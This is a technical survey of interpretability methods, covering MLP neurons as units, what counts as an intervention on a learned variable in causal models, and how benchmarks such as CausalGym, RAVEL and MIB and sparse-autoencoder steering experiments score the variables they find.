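The neurons concerned are the hidden units of a transformer's MLP layers. Unlike the residual stream, they have fixed axes, because the MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. Take two ReLU neurons with inputs (1, −1), which give the outputs (1, 0). If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (0, −1.41), ReLU turns them into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0). The rotation changes the network's behaviour, so it isn't just another description of the same network. We can still reorder the neurons,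 or rescale each one and adjust its outgoing weights, without changing the network's behaviour. The strongest theorems for SSAEs and causal representation learning leave the same ambiguity, but for neurons it follows from the architecture alone.

This explains a result of Arora and colleagues. Previous studies had measured neurons at the MLP's output, after a matrix had mixed them. When Arora and colleagues used the values before that matrix, circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them nearly eliminated it. For questions that require finding a city's state and then the state's capital, they also found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

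A fixed axis need not have a simple meaning, but Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it usually does. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous, but now attributes such cases mainly to flawed architectures and weak tools. Cammarata argues that many odd combinations in current models result from gradual growth. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. Cammarata presents these ideas as a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

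Results from Anthropic support the same conclusion using a different criterion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is a mixture, but it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels, but steer a model about as well as trained methods do, which matters more for intervention.

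This may simplify matters less than it seems to. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Keeping only the strongest 8% or so of a model's neurons in the layers they tested raised its prediction loss by just 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the sparsity figures come from a single model. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons for the same loss, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that plays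 one role on ordinary text could play a different one on inputs that nobody has sampled.

If the findings hold up, they remove much of the rotation problem. An SAE has to infer the strengths of its features from the activation, and the example with four directions shows that the answer may not be unique. Researchers can record the activations of neurons directly, because the network computes them. This helps even in the residual stream, which has no special axes of its own. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation, and if the stream were rotated, these vectors would rotate with it. Shone and Dunlap found that the vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. The rotation problem remains for the contributions of attention, because neurons provide no axes for them.

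Studying individual neurons doesn't determine which quantities should count as one variable. The circuit for subject–verb agreement has about 200 neurons, although "singular or plural" is a single variable in any sensible causal model of the task. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. To set a variable such as grammatical number or sentiment, a researcher still has to decide which neurons to change together and by how much.

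## What counts as an intervention on a learned variable

Researchers change a variable such as sentiment or grammatical number through a concrete procedure, like overwriting 200 neurons, adding a vector or retraining the network. A causal model contains only interventions like $do(Z = z)$, not these procedures. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) call the procedures actions. They show that a causal model makes no testable predictions about actions until someone specifies which actions count as which interventions, and that the most obvious way to specify this makes the causal model impossible to refute.

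### A prediction that cannot fail

Their paper opens with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, $A$ and $B$, and knows that they have no hidden common cause. Both have mean 0, $A$ has variance 1, $B$ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. A model in which $A$ causes $B$ fits the data as well as one in which $B$ causes $A$. Sofia is sure that $A$ causes $B$ and proposes a test. If Omar sets $B$ to 5, $A$ should keep its usual distribution.

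After Omar's first attempt, $B$ still varies, so Sofia asks for another. After the second, $B$ is always 5, but $A$ is always 1, so Sofia objects that Omar has also intervened on $A$. After the third, $B$ is always 5 and $A$ has its usual distribution, and Sofia concludes that her prediction was right.

Sofia's rejection of the first attempt was fair, because $B$ wasn't 5. But she rejected the second only because $A$ had changed, and the experiment was meant to test whether $A$ would change. Someone who believed that $B$ causes $A$ could be just as stubborn. In that model, setting $B$ to 5 gives $A$ a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, so this person would dismiss Omar's third attempt as an accidental intervention on $A$ and keep asking for another attempt until the mean was 2.5.

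Jørgensen and colleagues call a rule that matches actions to interventions an interpretation. Given an interpretation, a model is *interventionally valid* if its predictions hold for every action $a$ that counts as an intervention $d$:

$$a \text{ counts as } d \;\Rightarrow\; P_a(Z) = P_{M,d}(Z).$$

Here $P_a(Z)$ is the distribution of the variables after the action, and $P_{M,d}(Z)$ is the distribution that the model $M$ predicts for the intervention. Sofia's rule copies the mathematical definition of an intervention, so an action counts as setting $B$ to 5 if $B$ becomes 5 and all the other mechanisms stay as the model describes them. This condition holds exactly when the right-hand side of the formula is true, so under this rule every causal model that fits the ordinary data is interventionally valid, whichever way its arrows point.

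### Four reasonable requirements

A better rule should at least require an action to give the target variable the intended distribution. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four further requirements:

1. If an action has the results that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
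4. An action that creates a dependence between variables that the model's graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

They prove that any rule that meets all four requirements is equivalent to Sofia's rule, at least for actions that have some effect on the variables. Suppose an action counts as setting $B$ to 5. The fourth requirement ensures that its results are compatible with the graph, so some intervention in the model reproduces them exactly, even if it has to change every mechanism at once. The first requirement implies that the action also counts as this more complicated intervention. The third implies that it still counts as setting $B$ to 5, and the second implies that the two interventions have the same predicted results. An action therefore counts as setting $B$ to 5 only if its results match the model's prediction for that intervention.

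Researchers have to drop one of the requirements to make refutation possible. If they drop the fourth, a model can fail only if at least one pair of its variables has no arrow between them, so dropping it wouldn't help Omar.

Giving up the first lets us count only perfect interventions, which cut variables off from their causes. An action that only weakens $A$'s influence on $B$ then isn't an intervention on $B$, even if a soft intervention in the model describes it exactly. This prevents people from explaining away every failed prediction with an elaborate soft intervention. But the model then makes no predictions about soft interventions, which are often the only ones available. The model can also fail because of a single action that cuts one variable off from its causes and alters the mechanism of another.

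Giving up the second allows a more literal reading, in which any action that gives $B$ the intended distribution counts as an intervention on $B$, even if it changes other variables too. The action must still respect the graph, and $B$'s usual mechanism must not already explain the result. Omar's second attempt then counts as setting $B$ to 5, and also as setting $A$ to 1, so Sofia's prediction is false. This is a serious drawback if $A$ does cause $B$. Under this single-variable reading, one available action that changes two variables at once can be enough to make a model fail. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a fine-tuned set of actions for which a model fails but the same model with its arrow reversed is valid.

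One compromise is to count only the simplest action with the intended result as an intervention. In a study of how a week of smoking affects the heart, for example, smoking for a week while also starting to exercise would not count. But someone has to define simplicity without using the causal model, and the definition can determine whether the model is correct. Suppose people choose at random among six positions, three on the left and three on the right, and two of the three on the left bring a reward. A model predicts that going left brings a reward two thirds of the time. This prediction is correct if the simplest way of going left is to pick one of the three left positions at random, but wrong if it is to go to the nearest one and that position has no reward.

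This does not make experiments in medicine or physics circular. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that protocols, background knowledge and conventions usually settle what counts as an intervention, without anyone having to write it down. Epidemiologists similarly discuss when different versions of a treatment count as the same treatment. Learned variables are harder because there are no conventions for changing them.

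### Total cholesterol and heart disease

The best-known variable with no agreed way of changing it is total cholesterol, an example that Jørgensen and colleagues take from earlier work by Spirtes and Scheines. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. In their simplified version, LDL and HDL are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and heart disease is a score with mean

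$$2\,\mathrm{LDL} - \mathrm{HDL}$$

and variance 1 around that mean. A researcher who records only total cholesterol and heart disease finds a covariance of $2 - 1 = 1$ and a variance of 2 for the total. The best prediction of heart disease is therefore half of total cholesterol, and a causal model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise heart disease by 0.5.

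| How total cholesterol rises by 1 | Change in heart disease |
|---|---|
| LDL rises by 1 | +2 |
| HDL rises by 1 | −1 |
| LDL and HDL each rise by 0.5 | +0.5 |

The model correctly predicts only the last row. By Sofia's rule, only that row counts as an intervention on total cholesterol. The other two count as interventions on total cholesterol and heart disease together, so they don't refute the model. Under either of the two non-circular readings above, raising LDL alone counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, and the result refutes the model. The researcher can see this without knowing about LDL and HDL, because total cholesterol has risen by 1 and heart disease by 2.

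Reversing the arrow doesn't help. The variance of heart disease is 6, so the reversed model predicts that raising heart disease by 1 will raise total cholesterol by one sixth. But raising LDL by 0.5 raises heart disease by 1 and total cholesterol by 0.5. Under the single-variable reading, no causal model of these two variables predicts the effects of both kinds of change, even though the variables are correlated and measured correctly.

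### Several ways to change one concept in a language model

Suppose a network has two neurons with independent activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A probe measures sentiment as $a_1 + a_2$, and the later layers compute the output $2a_1 - a_2$. Adding a vector $v$ to the activations changes the probe's score by $v_1 + v_2$ and the output by $2v_1 - v_2$. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all raise the score by 1, but they change the output by +2, −1 and +0.5, respectively.

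A researcher would probably try (0.5, 0.5) first, because it lies along the probe's own direction. Its effect exactly matches the prediction from recorded activations, but this is very weak evidence that the score is a causal variable. When activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, steering along a probe's direction matches the prediction from recorded data for *any* linear function that the later layers compute. To test whether the score itself determines the output, the researcher would also have to raise the score in other ways.

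Joshi and colleagues make a related distinction between a control handle and a variable. A steering vector that reliably makes a model more polite is a control handle, but it may mix several concepts or work by a route the model doesn't normally use. They would want to see the vector work on other kinds of data, affect little besides politeness and combine properly with other interventions before calling it an internal variable. They also note that patching and steering change how the rest of the network processes a variable. The measured effect may therefore depend on where a patch comes from, how researchers insert it and how strong it is.

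Retraining leaves even more room for disagreement about what counts as an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest. Developers could use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, or constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback based on written principles. No convention settles whether these are the same intervention on honesty. Suppose developers measure honesty as the share of answers without a false statement. One method might raise that share by teaching the model to report what it knows, which would probably make it more useful. Another might do so by teaching the model to decline difficult questions, which would probably make it less useful. A theory of how honesty affects usefulness would have to specify which methods count as interventions on honesty and which other attributes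 may change along with it.

### Identified latents and new actions

Identifiability theorems show when data determine the latent variables, but they cover only the data that researchers already have. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this limit with two latents, $A$ and $B$, where $A$ causes $B$ and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Researchers have three datasets: one from ordinary conditions, one from an action that raises the mean of $A$ to 1, and one from an action that makes $B$ independent of $A$ and raises its mean to 1. If the mixing function is linear, an existing theorem guarantees that these datasets determine both latents up to order and scale.

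In the second dataset, the mean of $B$ is 0.5, because $B$ changes by half as much as $A$. Suppose another action gives $A$ the same distribution as in the second dataset but gives $B$ a mean of 1. Under both non-circular readings, this action counts as the same intervention on $A$. The model predicts a mean of 0.5 for $B$, so the model is not interventionally valid, even though its latents and graph are correct.

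In this example, it is reasonable to reply that the new action also changes $B$'s mechanism and that nobody meant the model to cover it. The failure is also partly due to how strict the two readings are. But anyone who replies this way is excluding the action because of the observed value of $B$, as Sofia did. To exclude it in advance, researchers need an assumption about every action people might take, and the theorem makes assumptions only about the actions that produced the data.

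With such an assumption, identifiability becomes much more useful. If every possible action behaves like an intervention on a single latent, then the true latents support a valid model under the single-variable reading, and so does every other solution in the same equivalence class (here, any reordering or smooth rescaling of the latents). Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that calling one of these solutions the "ground truth" is arbitrary. They also question von Kügelgen and colleagues' remark that the exact outcome of an intervention cannot be predicted when the scale is arbitrary. Setting an estimate to 3 means acting so that the estimate equals 3, and a model of the estimates predicts what the other estimates will then be. It remains unknown how an estimate of 3 translates into degrees or centimetres.

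### What makes a representation causal

Jørgensen and colleagues define a causal representation by what researchers can do with it. Given a set of interventions and an interpretation, a representation is causal if at least one causal model of its variables is interventionally valid. Most researchers in causal representation learning instead assume that certain latent variables are the causal ones and study how to recover them.

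By this definition, the same system can have many causal representations, and a coarse one may be valid even when a more detailed one is not. Suppose that $X_3 = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}$ and that people can set $X_1$, $X_2$ or both at once. Under the single-variable reading, the model with all three variables is invalid, because setting both also counts as setting $X_1$ alone, and the model then predicts that $X_2$ will vary as usual. Replacing $X_1$ and $X_2$ with their sum makes the model valid, because $X_3$ depends only on the sum and not on how the sum reached its value.

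This is why total cholesterol is a poor variable. Its two parts, LDL and HDL, have different effects on heart disease. If they were equally harmful, the total would be a good variable, and probably more convenient than the two separately.

The definition also admits a useless representation, a single variable that is 0 for every input. An action would count as an intervention on this variable only if it changed the variable's value, which no action can do, so the model makes no prediction that could fail. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this and list further properties that researchers may want, such as interventions that someone can carry out, at least one intervention for each variable, and little loss of information. Either of the last two would exclude the constant. The working definition given earlier also excludes it, because nobody can set a constant to a chosen value. They call the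 choice among the more interesting candidates a neglected question.

### Whether access to activations stops the regress

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction only moves these difficulties to a more detailed model, because it defines an intervention on a simple model by reference to the detailed one. For example, an action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol if it counts as a matching intervention on LDL and HDL. But deciding whether a new diet is an intervention on LDL alone would require a still more detailed model of the body, and so on without end.

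They add that standard definitions of abstraction weren't designed to preserve interventional validity. For example, describing a variable with four equally likely values by two binary digits (00, 01, 10 and 11) counts as an abstraction under a common definition. The digits are independent in ordinary data, so the two-digit model predicts that setting the second digit to 0 leaves the first random. But setting the original variable to its first value makes both digits 0, which contradicts that prediction under the single-variable reading. The same definition rules out the useful step of replacing $X_1$ and $X_2$ with their sum, because setting $X_1$ alone changes the sum without fixing it.

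Jørgensen and colleagues make an exception for artificial neural networks. A network's program is itself a causal model, and its graph is the network's architecture. A line of code that overwrites neuron 17 with 0.3 is clearly an intervention on neuron 17. Even Sofia's rule does no harm here, because researchers don't need an experiment to find out which causal model of the neurons is correct.

This stops the regress only at the level of neurons. The disputed question is usually which changes to the neurons count as a change in sentiment. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, begin with a thought experiment in which scientists can record neural activity in perfect detail and intervene on it with unlimited precision. The system implements a computation only if it divides into suitable parts whose causal relations mirror the computation's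 steps. The scientists could test any proposed division, but they would still have to come up with one.

In practice, the alignment map determines what counts as an intervention on a learned variable. If researchers may choose any map after seeing the results, they can find one that fits almost any algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues showed with unrestricted maps.

Distributed alignment search comes close to this too, because training selects what counts as setting the variable by whether the prediction comes true. Unlike Sofia, it searches only over rotations and stops at some point. After that, the subspace is fixed, so a failed swap on new inputs counts against the hypothesis. Accuracy measured only on the training pairs doesn't provide this protection, nor does accuracy that an untrained network can match.

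Swapping values in a fixed subspace is still only one kind of action. The swapped values come from other runs, so a successful swap doesn't guarantee that steering the same subspace will have the predicted effect, especially if steering produces activations outside their natural range. Retraining the model or rewriting the prompt can also change sentiment, but neither overwrites the subspace directly. Researchers can record what each action does to every weight and activation, but they still have to decide whether the actions count as the same intervention.

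### Meaning relative to the available interactions

Joshi and colleagues also do not rely on a true set of latents, but they start from evidence. They borrow the term "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it to mean what an environment makes possible for a particular agent. In their example, one of two iron filings is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up does not reveal the difference, but a magnet does. A network may likewise have structure that only certain experiments reveal, and people may not yet have a word for it.

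On this view, latent variables are like coordinates. Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same points, and neither is the true description. Two representations are equivalent if they behave identically under every available interaction, and a variable's meaning consists of the distinctions those interactions can reveal. If sentiment and topic always change together, researchers cannot determine which one a feature represents. The question becomes meaningful once they can obtain texts in which only one changes.

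The two papers agree that claims about variables depend on what people can do. Joshi and colleagues treat additional interactions as an advantage because they narrow the equivalence class, while Jørgensen and colleagues emphasize that each additional action is another chance for a model to fail. Cholesterol illustrates both points. If the only available drug raised LDL and HDL by equal amounts, a model that used total cholesterol would pass every test, and nobody could tell that the total had two parts with opposite effects. A second drug that raised only LDL would both reveal the parts and refute the model.

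Joshi and colleagues' account also assumes that someone can already recognise texts in which sentiment changes and topic doesn't, an assumption that Jørgensen and colleagues want researchers to state explicitly. Joshi and colleagues accept that human judgement enters here, through the choice of interactions and the interpretation of results, even when a method uses no labels. This is a minor difficulty for film reviews, since readers mostly agree about what is praise and what is a comedy. Judgement is much harder for a feature that has no familiar name, or for a concept like honesty, where two reasonable people could look at the same retrained model and disagree about whether only honesty had changed.

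## How the two fields score the variables they find

Scoring how much else had changed could settle part of such a disagreement, but researchers in causal representation learning usually score how closely the recovered variables correspond to known ones. Interpretability researchers more often change a variable and score the effect on the output. A variable can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other.

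### Correlation with known concepts

Most experiments in causal representation learning report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which averages the absolute correlation between each known concept and its best-matching feature. An MCC of 1 means every concept has a feature that matches it up to shift and scale.

A low MCC doesn't show what went wrong. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, therefore add four scores that Eastwood and colleagues developed. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of feature $i$ to a classifier that predicts concept $j$. Disentanglement $D$ is high if a feature predicts only one concept, and completeness $C$ is high if only one feature predicts a concept:

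$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij}\log R_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij}\log R_{ij}.$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1 if the importances in each sum add up to 1 and the logarithm's base is the number of terms. Informativeness is 1 minus the error of a classifier that predicts the concept from all the features together. Explicitness is high if a very simple classifier is enough to predict the concept.

As an example, take two independent concepts, sentiment $s$ and tense $t$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Three sets of features contain all the information about them:

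| Features | MCC | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ and $t$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed: $s+t$ and $s-t$ | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Split: $t$, and two features that share $s$ | 0.79 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |

In the split set, exactly one of the two sentiment features, chosen at random, is active when $s = 1$. Each correlates with sentiment at 0.58, so the MCC is (0.58 + 1)/2 = 0.79. Each feature predicts only one concept, so disentanglement is perfect. But two of the three features share sentiment equally, so sentiment's completeness is $1 + \log_3 0.5 = 0.37$, and the average with tense is 0.68. The mixed and split sets have similar MCCs, although changing a mixed feature would alter both concepts and changing a split feature would alter only part of one.

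These scores correspond roughly to the equivalence classes in identifiability theory. Perfect informativeness and explicitness mean that the features match the concepts up to an invertible linear map. If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all perfect, the features match the concepts one to one, up to reordering and rescaling.

Correlation can underrate a good variable or overrate a bad one. If a latent variable $Z$ follows a normal distribution and a method returns $Z^3$, the estimate is correct up to the smooth rescaling that many theorems allow, but its correlation with $Z$ is only 0.77. Conversely, if sentiment and topic correlate at 0.9 in the test data, a single feature that tracks sentiment gives an MCC of 0.95 for the pair, unless the researchers require a different feature for each concept.

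All these scores need data with known concept values, which is one reason so many tests use synthetic data. They also don't depend on what the network does with a feature. In the toy network with an unused copy of its input, the copy would still have a perfect correlation.

### Three benchmarks for interventions

CausalGym, RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) all score what happens when researchers swap part of a network's state.

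CausalGym (2024) covers linguistic tasks such as choosing a singular or plural verb. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, the score is the change in the log odds of the word expected after the source input over the word expected after the base input. A swap that moves the log odds of "are" over "is" from −2 to 1 scores 3. The score has no maximum, so it can keep rising after the model's answer has changed. Distributed alignment search (DAS) leads the benchmark, but much of its lead comes from the inflated effect discussed earlier.

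RAVEL, also from 2024, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Suppose researchers run a model on a question about Paris and replace the features for language with the values they take for Tokyo. The model should answer "Japanese" if asked about the language, but still "Europe" if asked about the continent. Copying the whole state fails the continent question because it changes every attribute.

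Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB* to compare methods on the same tasks, models and pairs of inputs, with a private test set to discourage overfitting. In one of its two tracks, researchers submit an alignment map and the location of a variable, and the benchmark computes interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). One variable is the carried digit in addition. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carried digit with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source has nothing to carry.

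The pairs have to distinguish between variables that usually change together. In MIB's multiple-choice task, the simple model first finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the correct answer is fourth, with the letter D, in the base question and first, with the letter K, in the source question. Swapping in the source's position should make the model output A, the first letter in the base question, but swapping in the source's letter should make it output K. If both questions used the letters A to D in order, both swaps would give A.

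*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB, which by then included RAVEL. The table gives IIA for Llama-3.1 8B in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS with an added non-linear step | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | 53 (65) |
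| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole state | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 35 (45) |

SAE features did no better than neurons, even though a mask trained on the task determined which features to swap. This is a poor result for SAEs, but it has little bearing on the recent case for neurons as units, because the "neurons" here are entries of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues and Cammarata studied.

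The non-linear step added 9 to 12 percentage points on the three city attributes and nothing on the carried digit. Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible maps can find variables that the network doesn't have. Arad and colleagues warn of this risk and ask for more controls. An even more flexible version scored about the same on the city attributes, so flexibility alone probably doesn't explain the gain. All these non-linear results come from one team.

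MIB's other track scores circuits. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct answer, measured in log odds, the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a network $\mathcal{N}$ is

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. Researchers compute $f$ for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards. One score is the average of $f$, which rewards circuits that do the task well. The other is the average distance between $f$ and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the whole network. If the network's preference is 4 and the empty circuit's is 0, a circuit with a preference of 8 has $f = 2$. This helps on the first score but counts as an error on the second.

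On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, one gradient-based method has an average faithfulness of 3.20 and an average distance from 1 of 0.04. These averages must come from different circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 2.20. The method can evidently find some circuits that reproduce the network's behavior and others that weight the right answer far more heavily than the network does.

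MIB also includes a small network with a known circuit, on which a perfect ranking of the connections would score 1 and random rankings scored 0.44. The best gradient-based method scored 0.81. Exact activation patching of one connection at a time scored only 0.28, although it had been the best method in the original comparison at imitating GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. *MIB* suggests that the cause may be that this slow method was run on fewer examples, or that it ignores how connections work together. Either way, a circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour without accurately showing its structure.

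Scores for interventions depend heavily on what researchers choose to test. A variable such as the carried digit gets a score only if someone proposes it. MIB's variable track leaves out examples that the model gets wrong, so a high IIA doesn't explain the model's mistakes. CausalGym and most of MIB also test one variable at a time, so a swap could change other concepts without affecting the score. RAVEL checks for side effects, but only on other attributes of the same city.

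### Four concepts in one dataset

Mueller and colleagues applied both kinds of score to the same features. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four labelled concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

Repeating training sentences in which two values occur together, such as positive sentiment and science, could raise the correlation between those values to any chosen level.

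They ran the sentences through two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. These were standard ReLU SAEs, Top-K SAEs, SpADE (which makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts) and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from differences between texts. For comparison, they used linear probes trained with labels, publicly available SAEs, the original activations and an SAE with random weights. Each probe predicted its own concept well and the others no better than chance, so the concepts were linearly separable in the activations.

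Probes had much higher MCCs than any SAE until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs were usually the best of the methods that didn't use labels. The public SAEs, trained on large amounts of ordinary text, did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences.

The MCC of SSAEs stayed level even when the two concept values were perfectly correlated in training. Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts this, but the guarantee for SSAEs requires some pairs of texts in which only one concept changes. They acknowledge in a footnote that no method can separate perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions. It is unclear why SSAEs did better than the theory guarantees.

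The other four scores show why the SAEs' MCCs were well below 1. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low. A probe's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten features. The SAEs resembled the split set in the example above, in which most features each respond to only one concept, but each concept has several features.

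Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective. They thought that if it failed, it would be because a single feature had too little effect on its own concept, rather than too much effect on other concepts.

To test this, they took the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then measured how the log odds of every concept value changed, according to probes on the model's final layer. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ after steering the feature for value $i$. The selectivity of feature $i$ and the independence of value $i$ are

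$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{ji}|},$$

where the sums leave out all values of the concept that $i$ belongs to. For example, suppose steering the "positive" feature raises positive sentiment by 3, raises science by 2, lowers news by 1 and raises past tense by 1. Its selectivity is 3/4. Independence considers the same value from the other side and is low if features for other concepts also change it.

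The table gives the average scores, with the best single feature or concept value in brackets. The correlation is between the two chosen values in the training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
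| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the intended concept, but every average is below 1, so the side effects together were typically larger than the intended effect. Correlation in the training data doesn't seem to be the main reason, because raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the selectivity of Top-K features in Pythia but increased it in Gemma.

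The scores are lower than they would be with fewer concept values, because the side effects are summed over about eight of them. A selectivity of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, so each is about half as large as the intended effect on average. At 0.84, each is about 15% as large. The sum also counts some changes twice, since a shift towards the past tense is also a shift away from the present. The scores are useful for comparing SAEs on these four concepts but can't be compared with scores from a dataset with more concepts.

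Some of the side effects may come from the method of steering. Five times a feature's highest activation is far outside the range the network normally produces, and Grant and colleagues showed that such values can activate unusual pathways. The feature that correlates best with a concept may also be the wrong one to steer. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. This would explain the results well, but it also supports their main conclusion, because the correlation scores did not reveal this difference.

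### Features that don't interact can still have side effects

A natural explanation for the side effects would be that the features interfere with one another. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features at once. They call two features *disjoint* if the effect of steering both equals the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta(i \text{ and } j) = \Delta(i) + \Delta(j).$$

The features passed almost perfectly. The separate effects predicted the joint effect with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 for every reported type of SAE, in both models and at both levels of correlation.

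A pair of features can be disjoint without being selective. Suppose steering feature A raises positive sentiment by 3 and science by 2, and steering feature B raises positive sentiment by 1 and science by 4. If steering both raises positive sentiment by 4 and science by 6, the features are disjoint because their effects add without interacting. But they aren't selective, because each one changes both concepts.

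If a network were linear from the steered layer onwards, every pair of features would be disjoint, no matter how badly each was aligned with a concept. The high $R^2$ values therefore suggest that these models respond almost linearly to steering, at least as the final-layer probes measure it, but they are not evidence that SAEs found the right features.

Disjointness is still useful because it makes side effects predictable. In the example, a researcher who steers A at full strength and B at minus half strength would raise positive sentiment by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and leave science unchanged (2 − 2 = 0). This combination is a better variable for positive sentiment than either feature, but finding it requires measuring what each feature does to both concepts, which a correlation score doesn't do. The combination would also have to work on new kinds of text, and the generated sentences are much less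 varied than ordinary writing.

### Sampling error and causal necessity

Interpretability papers often report a single score from a few thousand swaps without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats such a score as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. For any score between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives the number of swaps $n$ needed to estimate this average to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$:

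$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 738 swaps, and a margin of 2 points requires 4,612. MIB's multiple-choice task has 50 private test questions. Even with an exact method for yes-or-no outcomes, a score of 47 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 83% to 99%, so small differences on a test this small are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

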